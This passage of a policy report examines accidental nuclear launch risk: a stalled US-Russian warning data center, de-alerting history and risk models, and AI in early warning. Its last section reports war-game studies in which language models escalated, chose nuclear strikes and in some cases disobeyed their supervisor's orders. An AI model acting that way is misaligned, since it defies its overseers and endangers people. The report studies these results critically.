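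Missile defense better explains why Moscow lost interest. In the late 1990s, Russia promoted openness about missiles partly to weaken the American case for building defenses against them. Alberque and colleagues report that talks on carrying out both agreements stalled in 2001, when President George W. Bush took office and gave missile defense priority. In April 2007, two Russian officials told Arms Control Today that the center's fate was tied to an American plan to put ten interceptors in Poland. They objected to revealing sensitive information about Russia's warning system to a country that was deploying interceptors nearby. American officials were surprised, and still described the remaining problems as "relatively minor".

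The broader dispute over missile defense may explain the first six years of delay, but the Polish plan cannot. Moscow's position was also not always so firm. In the 2008 talks, while the plan was still in place, the head of the Russian delegation said it was important to have the center working soon. President Obama canceled the plan in 2009 in favor of a different system in Europe, but further talks on the center still made little progress.

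Distrust did not stop the two presidents from signing the June agreement a year after the war over Kosovo. The more specific worry was that taking part would reveal gaps in Russia's early-warning system. Under Phase I, Russia would have reported the American missile launches it detected. Washington knew when it had launched its own missiles, so it could have used missing reports to work out where Russia's system could not detect launches, even if the reports left out the names of satellites and radars. Poorer coverage would have increased both Russia's need for American data and the amount it revealed by taking part.

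Governments also saw less need for the center than its supporters had hoped. The 1988 agreement already required notice of launches of the missiles that worried both sides most, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers already transmitted those notices. Russia later built new radars and, from 2015, launched new warning satellites. The danger of a false alarm was never trivial, but preventing one would have brought no visible benefit, and a foreign military office in Moscow would have created problems immediately.

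Different obstacles blocked the center at different times. The legal dispute prevented construction in the early years, and Washington did not treat it as urgent. Missile defense then gave Moscow a reason to hold back. According to Alberque and colleagues, the two governments abandoned the effort after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By then, the collapse of relations over Ukraine would probably have ended it anyway.

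### Do narrow agreements last longer?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that "modest, narrow, and more clearly defined" notification agreements endure, while broader and more intrusive ones often fail. The 1988 agreement is their best example of one that has endured. Interfax's *Russia, U.S. continue to pre-notify each other of ICBM launches* reports that Russia's missile commander said again in December 2024 that both sides were observing it. The Moscow center and the December 2000 memorandum are examples of the broader kind that failed, but they count as one failure because the memorandum depended on the center.

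The paper's other main example of an ambitious failure is a NATO-Russian project to share data on aircraft through coordination centers in Warsaw and Moscow. It ran years late, but the two sides declared it operational in 2011 and held exercises with it three years in a row. NATO and Russia abandoned it in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. So an ambitious system could be built, but it did not survive a crisis that the 1988 agreement survived. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and both involved Russia during the same decline in relations with the West.

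There are also two exceptions. The first START treaty required intrusive inspections yet lasted its full 15 years, although it also limited weapons, which gave each side more reason to keep it. SALT II's requirement to give notice of launches was narrow, but it failed along with the rest of the treaty. The 1988 agreement on launch notices avoided this because it was separate from START.

This history suggests that whether an agreement can take effect on its own may matter as much as its scope. The launch notices planned in December 2000 were not especially intrusive, but they could not begin until the center was built, and construction had to wait for a liability agreement. The delay also led Washington to withhold its launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct until 2010.

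A proposal in Small Wars Journal (2026) would revive joint data centers and include China, but it links them to an agreement on missile defenses and offensive forces. Missile defense may well need its own agreement, but a data center that had to wait for one could remain unbuilt for another 25 years. It would be easier to start by sending the December 2000 notices through the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already have staff, equipment and a legal basis for carrying new messages. Neither government would have to build anything or reveal what its satellites can detect, although commanders would still lack the independent check they need during a false alarm.

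## Lowering alert levels: what was done and what de-alerting would require

The center planned for Moscow would have helped leaders judge an alarm in the few minutes they have, while lowering alert levels would give them hours or days. In 1991 American and Soviet leaders lowered alert levels for part of their forces, and specialists have argued ever since about whether to do the same for the missiles that can still be launched within minutes.

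Detargeting, de-alerting and giving up launch on warning are often confused. Detargeting changes the target stored in a missile's computer. De-alerting lengthens the time it takes to launch the missile. Giving up launch on warning is a decision about how leaders will act and requires no change to the missiles. Suppose a president believes a false alarm and wants to fire. If the country has only detargeted its missiles, crews select a target and launch within minutes. If it has de-alerted them, crews cannot carry out the order for hours, and by then the absence of any explosion will have shown that the alarm was false. If it has given up launch on warning, the missiles can still be launched, and whether they are depends on whether the president keeps to the policy under pressure.

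Critics call the present arrangement "hair-trigger alert", a phrase the Pentagon dislikes. James Miller, a senior defense official, told Congress that parts of the American force could fire quickly on the president's order, but that a "robust system of safeguards" prevented accidental or unauthorized launches (Aftergood, *DoD Responds to Questions on Nuclear Targeting*, 2012). Both descriptions can be accurate, because codes and two-person rules stop a launch that no president ordered but not one that a president validly orders because of a false alarm.

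### The stand-downs of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after hard-liners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced nuclear cuts that did not depend on a treaty. The next day, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to stand down from alerts they had kept up for more than 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Bush also ended the alert for the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines. These steps took only a few days, according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), the best-known proposal for further de-alerting.

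Gorbachev replied a week later. He ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six missile submarines, promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness, and confined rail-mobile missiles to their garrisons. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, which may help explain his quick reply.

Crews took the Minuteman IIs out of service in stages. They removed the panels used to enable a launch from the control centers and, over a few days, fitted safety switches at the silos. Later they took out the warheads and then the missiles. The last silo was destroyed at the end of 1997. These details come from *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique written at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Bailey and Barish object to calling this de-alerting, a term they reserve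 for weapons that a country intends to keep. They call it deactivation, because the United States had already agreed to scrap the Minuteman IIs under the first START treaty and so needed no plan for bringing them back.

By that stricter definition, the bombers are the main American example. The Air Force put their weapons into storage and kept the aircraft, partly for safety and partly to save money, and the bombers have stayed off alert since. Hundreds of their weapons are stored at the bomber bases, and crews could load them within days or weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. This is encouraging, but bombers were the easiest forces to take off alert because they take hours to reach their targets and the United States still had hundreds of missiles on alert in 1991.

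### The detargeting pledge of 1994

In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), signed on 14 January, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop targeting their strategic missiles by 30 May. Until then, American missiles had been kept ready with a target from the war plan already selected. According to a White House statement (1994), Trident I, Trident II and MX missiles would hold no target. Crews would set the Minuteman III missiles to points in the ocean because their older computers needed a constant reference for alignment.

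Supporters saw a modest safety benefit, because a missile launched by accident would not hit a city or a base. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) ‘Detargeting’ Pledge* (1997) reports that Bruce Blair, who studied command systems at the Brookings Institution, disputed this. He argued that a Russian missile fired without a set target would automatically return to its previous one. If so, the pledge does more to protect Russians from an accidental American launch than to protect Americans from a Russian one.

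The pledge is also very easy to reverse. Blair and his co-authors wrote that commanders could reload targets within seconds, and the Federation of American Scientists gives a range of seconds to minutes. Neither country can check what is in the other's computers. Miller told Congress in 2011 that American missiles were still set to the open ocean. That setting applies from day to day, but the war plans still assign real targets for use when an order comes, which is why Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that the two sides still aimed thousands of weapons at each other. If a president believed a false alarm, detargeting would make almost no difference.

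### The deactivation planned under START II

START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia could not afford to dismantle its missiles and build replacements by the original deadline. At Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to allow five more years for dismantling, until the end of 2007. In return, both sides would deactivate the missiles due for dismantling by the end of 2003, either removing their warheads or taking other steps to be agreed.

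This applied to 50 American MX missiles, which carried 500 warheads, and 46 Russian SS-24s, which carried 460. It also applied to a much larger group of Russian silo-based missiles, including about 180 SS-18s with ten warheads each. The United States wanted Russia to remove the warheads. Russian experts replied that they had nowhere to store so many. They considered blocking the silo lids, taking out the batteries that power the guidance system in flight, or replacing the nose cones with flat covers that would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying.

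The two governments never had to settle the question, because START II never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses. By 2005, the United States had retired its MX missiles anyway.

### Ways to slow a launch

In 1997, Blair and colleagues listed ways to slow a launch, and Bailey and Barish responded to most of them a year later. The table draws on both. The delays are rough estimates, and many of the missiles have changed since then.

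| Method | Delay gained | How the other side could check | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin open the switches that ignite a silo missile's engines | Hours | Inspectors in the silos | Crews enter each silo and remove the pins |
| Remove batteries or guidance parts | Hours | Inspectors, or electronic seals that report by satellite | Crews refit the parts |
| Remove warheads | Weeks for a whole force | Satellites watch for the work; inspectors look at the missiles | Crews bring the warheads back and refit them |
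| Disable the device that opens a silo lid | As long as it takes to bring up a large crane | Inspectors; satellites might see the crane | Crews lift the lid by crane or blast it open |
| Disable truck-mounted launchers | A few hours | Inspectors in the garages | Crews repair the launchers |
| Keep submarines at sea on modified alert | 18 to 24 hours | No practical method yet | Crews remove the plates that cover the launch tubes and finish other preparations |
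| Keep submarines far from the other country | None for the owner; perhaps 15 to 20 minutes more warning for the other side | Exchange of position data, by methods still to be worked out | Submarines sail back |
| Keep launch codes off submarines | As long as it takes to send the codes by slow, low-frequency radio | No method | Headquarters transmits the codes |

In 1997 about half of the American submarines at sea were already on modified alert because they were still on their way to their launch stations. American crews could lengthen the time needed to launch by removing the missiles' guidance systems and storing them on board. Russian crews could not do this because they had no access to their missiles from inside the submarine.

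Unlike the other measures in the table, moving submarines farther from the other country leaves their missiles ready to launch but makes them take about as long to arrive as land-based ones. This gives leaders on the other side more time to check an alarm. Both countries' submarine missiles have the range for this. The change is also slow to reverse. American, British and French submarines in the North Atlantic used to patrol about 3,200 kilometers from Moscow, and one that had pulled back to 8,000 kilometers would need five or six days at 20 knots to return. However, the other side might not notice it coming.

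Among the measures for land-based missiles, removing warheads delays a launch the most and is the easiest to verify. It also leaves a force most exposed, because a hardened silo protects a warhead better than a storage building. The measures involving pins and batteries leave the warheads in place, but satellites cannot detect these changes. Blair and his co-authors expected inspectors to check such measures during visits already permitted under the first START treaty. Those visits no longer take place, and the Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases any time soon.

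### A simple model of the risk

A short formula shows what de-alerting can and cannot change:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that leaders believe one × chance that they launch before anyone corrects it

The public record includes about six serious alarms in the two countries since 1979. Governments may have kept others secret, so this estimate uses a rate of one every five years, or 0.2 a year. If leaders believed one in 20 of these alarms, and launched before the correction in one of every ten of those cases, the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 (the first row of the table), or about 5 percent over 50 years. The assumed rates and the resulting risks are illustrative.

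| Situation | False alarms per year | Chance believed | Chance of launch before correction | Yearly risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missiles ready within minutes | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Leaders have better warning data | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Submarines stay far away | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Every missile needs a day to prepare | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |

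De-alerting mainly changes the last of the three terms, by delaying launch long enough for a false alarm to be corrected. Sensors still fail as often, and leaders may be just as frightened. The extra time would matter more if AI in warning systems produced errors that operators took longer to recognize.

The last row holds only if a country de-alerts every missile. If it de-alerts half, a president who believes a false alarm can still fire the other half, so a mistaken attack would be smaller but hardly less likely. If leaders in a crisis were ready to believe half of all alarms instead of one in 20, the risk would rise tenfold, and one month of crisis would be nearly as dangerous as a whole calm year. De-alerting would not reduce the risk during that month if both sides reversed it when the crisis began.

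### The estimate by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

The most detailed public calculation is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which takes its false-alarm rates from American figures for 1977 to 1983. In those years NORAD officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about a possible missile launch detected by one type of sensor, and either none or two a year at the next level, when a second type of sensor seemed to confirm the first. As far as is publicly known, the United States has never reached the third level, which brings in the president.

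In the model, alarms arrive at random, and a computer draws each uncertain number 10,000 times from a range of plausible values. During a crisis, an alarm from only one type of sensor can reach the president if nobody explains it in time. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time it takes to explain one. If the average were three minutes, 19 percent of alarms would remain unexplained after five minutes, but fewer than 1 percent after fifteen. Moving submarines back has a large effect in the results because it allows more time to explain an alarm.

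One version of the model allows for a mistaken launch at any time, and the other assumes that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | At any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Range containing 90 percent of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country moves its submarines back | 0.5% | 0.1% |
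| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, so we cannot really tell from the model how likely a mistaken launch is. This is largely because no leader has ever ordered one. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm that had reached a president as a possible attack, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Their formula for events that have never happened starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely. After one alarm without a launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three. If Pavel Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin in time to matter, there are no cases to count, and the formula gives one in two. It seems odd that removing a near miss from the record raises the estimate.

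The paper also assumed that Russian systems behave like American ones and that false-alarm rates had not changed in 30 years. In its check against history, 37 years without a nuclear war counted against any average estimate above 8 percent a year. Half a century without one lowers that ceiling to about 6 percent, still well above the paper's mean estimate of 2 percent.

The comparisons between options are more useful than the totals, though some follow directly from the assumptions. In the model, a country at lowered alert never launches by mistake, so lowering alert half the time in both countries removes about half of the risk. A more interesting result is that calm periods and crises each account for about half of the average risk. If that is right, de-alerting could remove up to half of the risk even if both sides abandoned it in every crisis. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020),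 where the authors worked, cautions that someone should first study how these options affect other risks, including deliberate war.

### The arguments against de-alerting

Bailey and Barish focus on deliberate war. They expect that after de-alerting, each side in a crisis would race to ready its missiles for fear that the other would finish first. Both would practice for this in peacetime and might cut corners on safety. A cautious government might instead delay re-alerting to avoid seeming aggressive, and so leave itself open to attack.

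De-alerting could create a race to re-arm, and this danger is clearest with stored warheads. The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each. An attacker would need at least 400 warheads to destroy them in their silos. If the Air Force moved those warheads into a few storage sites, a handful of weapons might be enough. If each side could refit 20 missiles a day, a country that started one day early would have 20 missiles ready while the other had none. Those 20 missiles would be far too few to attack 400 silos but more than enough to attack the storage sites. Both governments would know this, so each would want to start refitting first.

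The reply is that land-based missiles are only part of each force. Under Blair and his co-authors' plan, six American submarines would have stayed hidden at sea with up to 576 warheads, and pinned missiles would have remained in about 500 silos. No attacker could expect to escape retaliation, so an American president would have had little reason to race.

The reply is weaker for Russia. In 1997 Russia usually had only two missile submarines at sea and one or two regiments of mobile missiles out of their garages. Its General Staff apparently feared that only tens of missiles would survive an American attack. Blair and his co-authors recognized the imbalance and wanted the United States to de-alert first, starting with the warheads best able to destroy Russian silos and command posts. The 1991 confinement of Russia's rail missiles to their garrisons also supports the critics, because it made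 the missiles slower to disperse and easier to hit. Blair and his co-authors list the confined trains among the weaknesses that led Russia to prepare other missiles for launch on warning.

There is little evidence about whether a race to re-alert would happen. No crisis since 1991 has led to a race to put bombers back on alert, but both sides had missiles ready, so neither would have gained by re-alerting its bombers first. In February 2022 President Putin announced a higher state of readiness for Russia's nuclear forces, and the United States chose not to respond in kind. American officials had seen little actual change in those forces, so the episode tested the US response to an announcement more than to a change in readiness.

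Verification is the other main objection to de-alerting. Bailey and Barish argue that a country could keep undeclared warheads, build a backup for a removed part or blow open a blocked silo lid. Electronic seals would help monitor removed parts, but not undeclared duplicates. For submarines at sea, evidence good enough to prove a submarine's location may also help the other side sink it.

Podvig suggests de-alerting without verification. Each country would keep its forces off alert most of the time and change their status secretly. An attacker could never be sure of finding the forces unready, so it would have no good moment to strike. Because neither side would see the other's forces return to alert, doing so would not set off a race. This works only if the changes stay secret, and it would become dangerous if one side learned to detect them before the other did. Secret de-alerting also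 gives the other country no reassurance, but an American measure that prevents a mistaken American launch protects Russia even if Russia cannot see it.

The Canadian group Science for Peace makes a similar argument for giving up launch on warning, a policy change that it says needs no verification. No weapon has to move, and an attacker would have to assume that the policy might be reversed. Giving up launch on warning avoids nearly every objection above, but it leaves the missiles ready to fire and relies on a frightened leader to keep a promise. An order requiring crews to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions would be somewhat harder to break, since a president would have to override it during an alarm.

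Bailey and Barish also raise practical problems. Warheads are easier to steal or sabotage when they are separate from their missiles, and equipment that crews switch off may fail when they switch it back on. Removing nuclear weapons from bombers, however, improves safety, because the aircraft can't then drop them in a crash, as a bomber did over North Carolina in 1961. The best approach therefore depends on the weapon. Pulling submarines back seems the most defensible first step. It adds time where leaders now have least, does not put warheads in storage sites, and leaves each country able to retaliate.

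### Weapons on alert and government positions in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the world's nuclear arsenals held an estimated 12,187 warheads, of which 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the number on high alert as between 2,100 and 2,200, all on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of these were American or Russian, and Britain and France had smaller numbers. In 1997 Blair and his co-authors counted more than 5,000 American and Russian warheads that could be fired within half an hour. Most of the drop since then probably came from having fewer weapons. The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, and the chance of a mistaken launch depends more on that readiness than on the total number of warheads.

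The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles. Since 400 are on land, roughly 970 must be on submarines, some of which are in port at any given time. Another 300 weapons at American bomber bases count as deployed but are not on alert. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs with about 892 deployed warheads. These estimates have become harder to check since New START's data exchanges ended.

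American policy has not moved toward de-alerting. The Air Force expects to keep Minuteman IIIs in service until at least 2050 because their replacement, the Sentinel, is years late. In July 2025 Congress voted money to help the Navy reopen submarine missile tubes that it had closed to comply with New START. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended preparing to put some bombers back on continuous alert, which would undo part of what Bush did in 1991. Outside government, the Nuclear Threat Initiative still calls for taking American and Russian weapons off "prompt-launch" status.

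Russia's public statements in early 2026 were about the conditions for talks, not alert levels. Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov said on 3 February that a dialogue on strategic stability would need "far-reaching shifts" in overall American policy toward Russia. Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles than the United States does, so it is unlikely to give up launch on warning while the United States keeps the option.

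China has long been closer than the United States or Russia to what de-alerting advocates want. It is believed to store the great majority of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their missiles. That may be starting to change as China moves toward an ability to launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 Chinese warheads may now be with operational forces, and the Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, though it is not known whether any carry warheads. In February 2026 Beijing declined to join nuclear disarmament talks for now, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China could promise to keep most warheads in storage without accepting a limit on their number, but the promise would be hard to verify for the same reasons as in the other two countries.

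## How AI changes the risk of a mistaken launch

Lower alert levels would give leaders more time to check an alarm. Artificial intelligence might instead let them check more in the minutes they already have. It could also introduce new errors, so whether it reduces the risk of a mistaken launch depends on what the software does and how much officers rely on it.

### Where militaries use AI or plan to

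*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five functions of American nuclear command and control: detecting and assessing an attack, planning, bringing the president and advisers together, passing on the president's orders, and directing the forces. AI could assist with all five without ordering a launch.

American officials have said more about AI's role in nuclear systems than Russian or Chinese ones. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. In August 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, speaking about war in general, said that the first country to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command "will have a profound, possibly existential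 advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Congress has stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to change how they process, verify and present information. These statements describe intentions and principles but do not identify any AI program now running in the nuclear system.

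Russian statements about military AI concern the battlefield. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov said in December 2025 that AI would make decisions more efficient for "commanders and officers at all levels" (TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025)). In November 2026 a deputy minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, said the armed forces were introducing AI to help with battlefield decisions and had begun testing some of it in combat, the state outlet Sputnik reported. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia has built common technical standards for its command networks, but that institutional problems still limit how well the networks fit together. None of this shows what AI does in Russia's nuclear forces. China has revealed even less about its warning and command systems.

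*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including all three of these, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments can fairly easily disavow a machine that launches by itself, and argues that AI's military effects depend more on how organizations use it. A president could keep the promise of human control and still order a launch because software misread a sensor.

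### Perimeter

Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, is the closest known approach to a machine that orders a launch, and it is much older than modern AI. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) identified this as an exercise of Perimeter, which Soviet engineers had devised in the 1970s so that the arsenal could still be launched after an attack on Moscow.

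According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, leaders switch the system on when they fear an attack. Sensors then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, while the system checks whether it can still reach the military leadership. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a small crew in a deep bunker can fire command missiles, which radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. Blair's 1993 article instead describes an automatic launch once the top commanders are dead. The public evidence does not settle whether the system has such a mode.

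Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and "has even been improved", but he did not explain how. He added that the system could launch only the missiles that survived an attack (Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*).

A false satellite warning should not be enough to set Perimeter off, because the system must first detect explosions. Two Soviet veterans familiar with it told *Wired* that it was meant to restrain their own leaders, who could wait out a doubtful alarm because retaliation was assured (WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). That is plausible, and it would make Perimeter safer than launch on warning in at least one respect. The system would be most dangerous if leaders switched it on during a crisis and a nuclear accident then coincided with a communications failure. A crew in the bunker might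 recognize the coincidence. Replacing the crew with software would remove that chance, but there is no public evidence that Russia has done so.

### Five ways AI could make a mistake more likely

Machine-learning software learns from examples, but no large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so engineers have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations instead. The software may perform very well until something happens that its designers did not foresee, such as the sunlight on clouds that set off a false alarm in the Soviet early-warning system in 1983. It may also give its mistake a high confidence score, even when the event is unlike anything in its training data. More data on ordinary launches would not necessarily prevent such errors.

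Officers might catch the error, as Petrov did, but people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had little time and fired, killing both airmen aboard the aircraft. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. A nuclear warning officer would have better communications and more colleagues to ask, but would have only two or three minutes and might have watched the same software give correct answers for ten years. Petrov distrusted a new system that he knew had flaws, whereas an officer with a better system would have less reason to doubt a false alarm.

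Bad data can also make a false attack look real. In 1979, data from a drill accidentally reached the live displays. An intruder could try to do the same deliberately, or tamper with the software's training data so that it later misreads a certain pattern. Shcherbinin has accused Ukraine of using AI to interfere with Russian military systems, according to TASS's *Ukraine uses AI to interfere with Russian military systems*. Nuclear networks are better isolated than battlefield ones, and forging a launch order would also require defeating the codes. It would be easier to forge supporting evidence that makes leaders more willing to believe an alarm, such as intercepted conversations or videos of troops moving.

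By speeding up conventional fighting, AI could leave leaders less time to make decisions even before there is a nuclear alarm. The Russian news outlet RBC (2026) summarizes a warning in *The Economist* that two armies using AI could act faster than people can judge the consequences, and that a clash could escalate beyond anyone's control as a result. If automated systems destroyed a radar or satellite that served both conventional and nuclear forces, the side that lost it would have less warning data and might interpret the loss as preparation for a nuclear strike.

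The remaining danger is that AI, even when it works correctly, could help an enemy find hidden missiles. Countries keep missiles on trucks and submarines because these are hard to find. AI can search satellite images far faster than analysts can, and compare them with radio signals and other clues. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers among 100,000 similar trucks. Software that classifies each vehicle correctly 99.9 percent of the time would find nearly all the launchers and wrongly flag about 100 other trucks. An attacker with several hundred spare warheads could target all of the roughly 200 flagged vehicles, although many would have moved before the warheads arrived. Submarines are much harder to find, because water blocks most of the signals that satellites and aircraft rely on.

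A country with mobile missiles cannot know how well an adversary's software can track them and may assume the worst. It could keep more launchers on the road, put more missiles on high alert, or plan to launch on warning of an attack. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) argued that leaving each side only about 500 warheads on high alert would not make an accidental launch less likely, because it would do little about the vulnerability of Russia's forces to a first strike. Better tracking would increase that vulnerability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI's threat to a country's ability to retaliate as a separate area of risk from AI inside command systems. A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would not address that threat.

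### How much to believe an alarm

If attacks are rare enough, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even when it is right 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector makes one judgment a day, reports 99.9 percent of real attacks, and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 in 365,000 a day.

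The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

The odds of an attack before the alarm are about 1 to 365,000. The term in brackets is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999, so the odds after the alarm are about 1 to 365, a 0.27 percent chance that the attack is real. In a century the detector would give about 36 false alarms, while the expected number of real attacks would be 0.1.

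The table shows the effect of more evidence. The rows with extra minutes use the formula from Barrett and colleagues' model and assume that explaining a false alarm takes three minutes on average.

| Evidence of an attack | Chance it is real | False alarms per century that get this far |
|---|---:|---:|
| One detector | 0.27% | 36 |
| One detector, alarm unexplained after 5 minutes | 1.4% | 7 |
| One detector, alarm unexplained after 15 minutes | 29% | 0.25 |
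| One detector that is right 99.99% of the time | 2.7% | 4 |
| Two independent detectors, each right 99.9% of the time | 73% | 0.04 |
| Two such detectors that share the cause of one false alarm in ten | 2.6% | 4 |

Adding an independent second detector reduces the risk of a mistaken launch far more than making the first one ten times as accurate. But most of the benefit disappears if even a tenth of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that also affects the second. Two sensors are no longer independent if the same AI program interprets data from both, or if engineers trained a separate program for each on the same simulations. A satellite and a radar could then make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

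If the second detector works independently and detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls back to about 1 in 365,000. Russia may have trouble getting such an independent check. *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists four warning satellites that may have been working in January 2026. AI can interpret the data from those satellites faster, but it cannot replace observations they did not make.

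The calculation depends on the assumed chance of an attack, which is higher during a crisis. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 on a given day, the same single alarm would have a 50 percent chance of being real, and leaders would be right to take it more seriously. However, they would have to guess the starting figure, and fear could lead them to guess too high. Nor can anyone measure how reliably a detector would report a real attack, because there has never been one for it to detect.

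### War games with language models

Experimenters have also tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in imaginary nuclear crises. In an experiment published in 2024, all the models tested escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes both. Three more experiments followed in 2026.

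In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models for a single move in a board game where launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Jensen and colleagues gave models written scenarios and a fixed list of options, in random order, and repeated every question five times.

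| Experiment | Models | Size | How often models chose nuclear options |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games; strategic nuclear threats in 76% |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language, or 3,240 in all | From 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, when asked in English and already winning |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation; about 380,000 responses | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of escalation responses; actual use in under 2% |

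King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives the percentages for Payne's games. Each is the share of games in which at least one side crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games against Payne's other players, launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs under every condition, and chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its escalation responses in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. The measures differ because a long game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. Even so, such a wide spread suggests that the set-up explains much of the result. The reasoning language also mattered. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese, its launch rate on an English prompt fell from 93 to 37 percent.

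Payne's findings on deadlines and accidents bear on unintended war. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline but in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Two of the three full nuclear wars happened when accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond an already extreme choice. Once a model had used tactical weapons, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time, according to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*.

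*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that such games show how language models behave and very little about how human leaders would. It attributes the escalation to the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is reasonable but hard to test, because developers do not disclose what they train on.

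None of the three experiments resembles a real command system. They included no satellites, launch codes or duty officers. Apart from Payne's accidents, little in them required the models to judge whether a reported attack had happened, which is the central problem in a false alarm. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The results apply only to the model versions tested, and developers have since released newer ones.

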